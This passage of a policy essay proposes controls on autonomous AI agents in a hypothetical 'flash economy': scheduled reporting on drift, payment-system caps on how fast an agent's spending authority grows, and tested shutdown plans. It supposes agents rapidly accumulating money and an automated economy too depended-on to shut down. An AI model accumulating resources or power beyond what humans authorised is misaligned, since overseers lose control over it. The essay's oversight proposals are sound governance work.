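Existing reporting duties for AI mostly concern incidents. California, for example, has required large AI developers since January 2026 to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Incident reporting suits a break-in or a cascade. For drift, companies would have to report on a schedule even when nothing had gone wrong, as they already do with their accounts. Such reports take little work to produce, but they change nothing unless someone with the power to act reads them.

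Spending limits work even if nobody is watching. The most useful kind would restrict how fast an agent's spending authority can grow. An agent that starts with $1 million and doubles its money every month controls about $4.1 billion after a year. If its spending authority can rise by only 10 percent a month without a new human decision, that authority reaches about $3.1 million over the same period. In the flash economy, such a limit would apply from day 1, when no official had reason to worry. It would have to be built into the payment system, not the agent's own software, so that it could stop a payment, which Knight's limit could not do. GasCoin exists outside the banks, so banks could enforce the limit only when DAOs exchanged GasCoin for ordinary money or bought from companies that wanted dollars.

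A tested shutdown plan addresses the later part of Collingridge's problem, when people know about the harm but depend on the thing causing it. Large American banks must already write plans, known as living wills, for their own failure. In April 2016, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks as not credible, more than five years after Congress required them. An automated food supplier's plan would have to name the people who could run its farms by hand. The supplier would also have to test the plan on some of the farms every year, because those people would retire or, without practice, forget how to run them.

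Governments may not use even a good shutdown plan. When Credit Suisse ran into trouble in March 2023, Swiss regulators had a plan ready for winding it up, but they arranged a sale to its rival UBS over a weekend instead because they feared what the plan would do to markets. A government would probably be even more reluctant to shut down an automated economy that millions of householders were grateful for. Repeated partial shutdowns, in ordinary years when little was at stake, would at least give it some idea of how much damage a full one would do.
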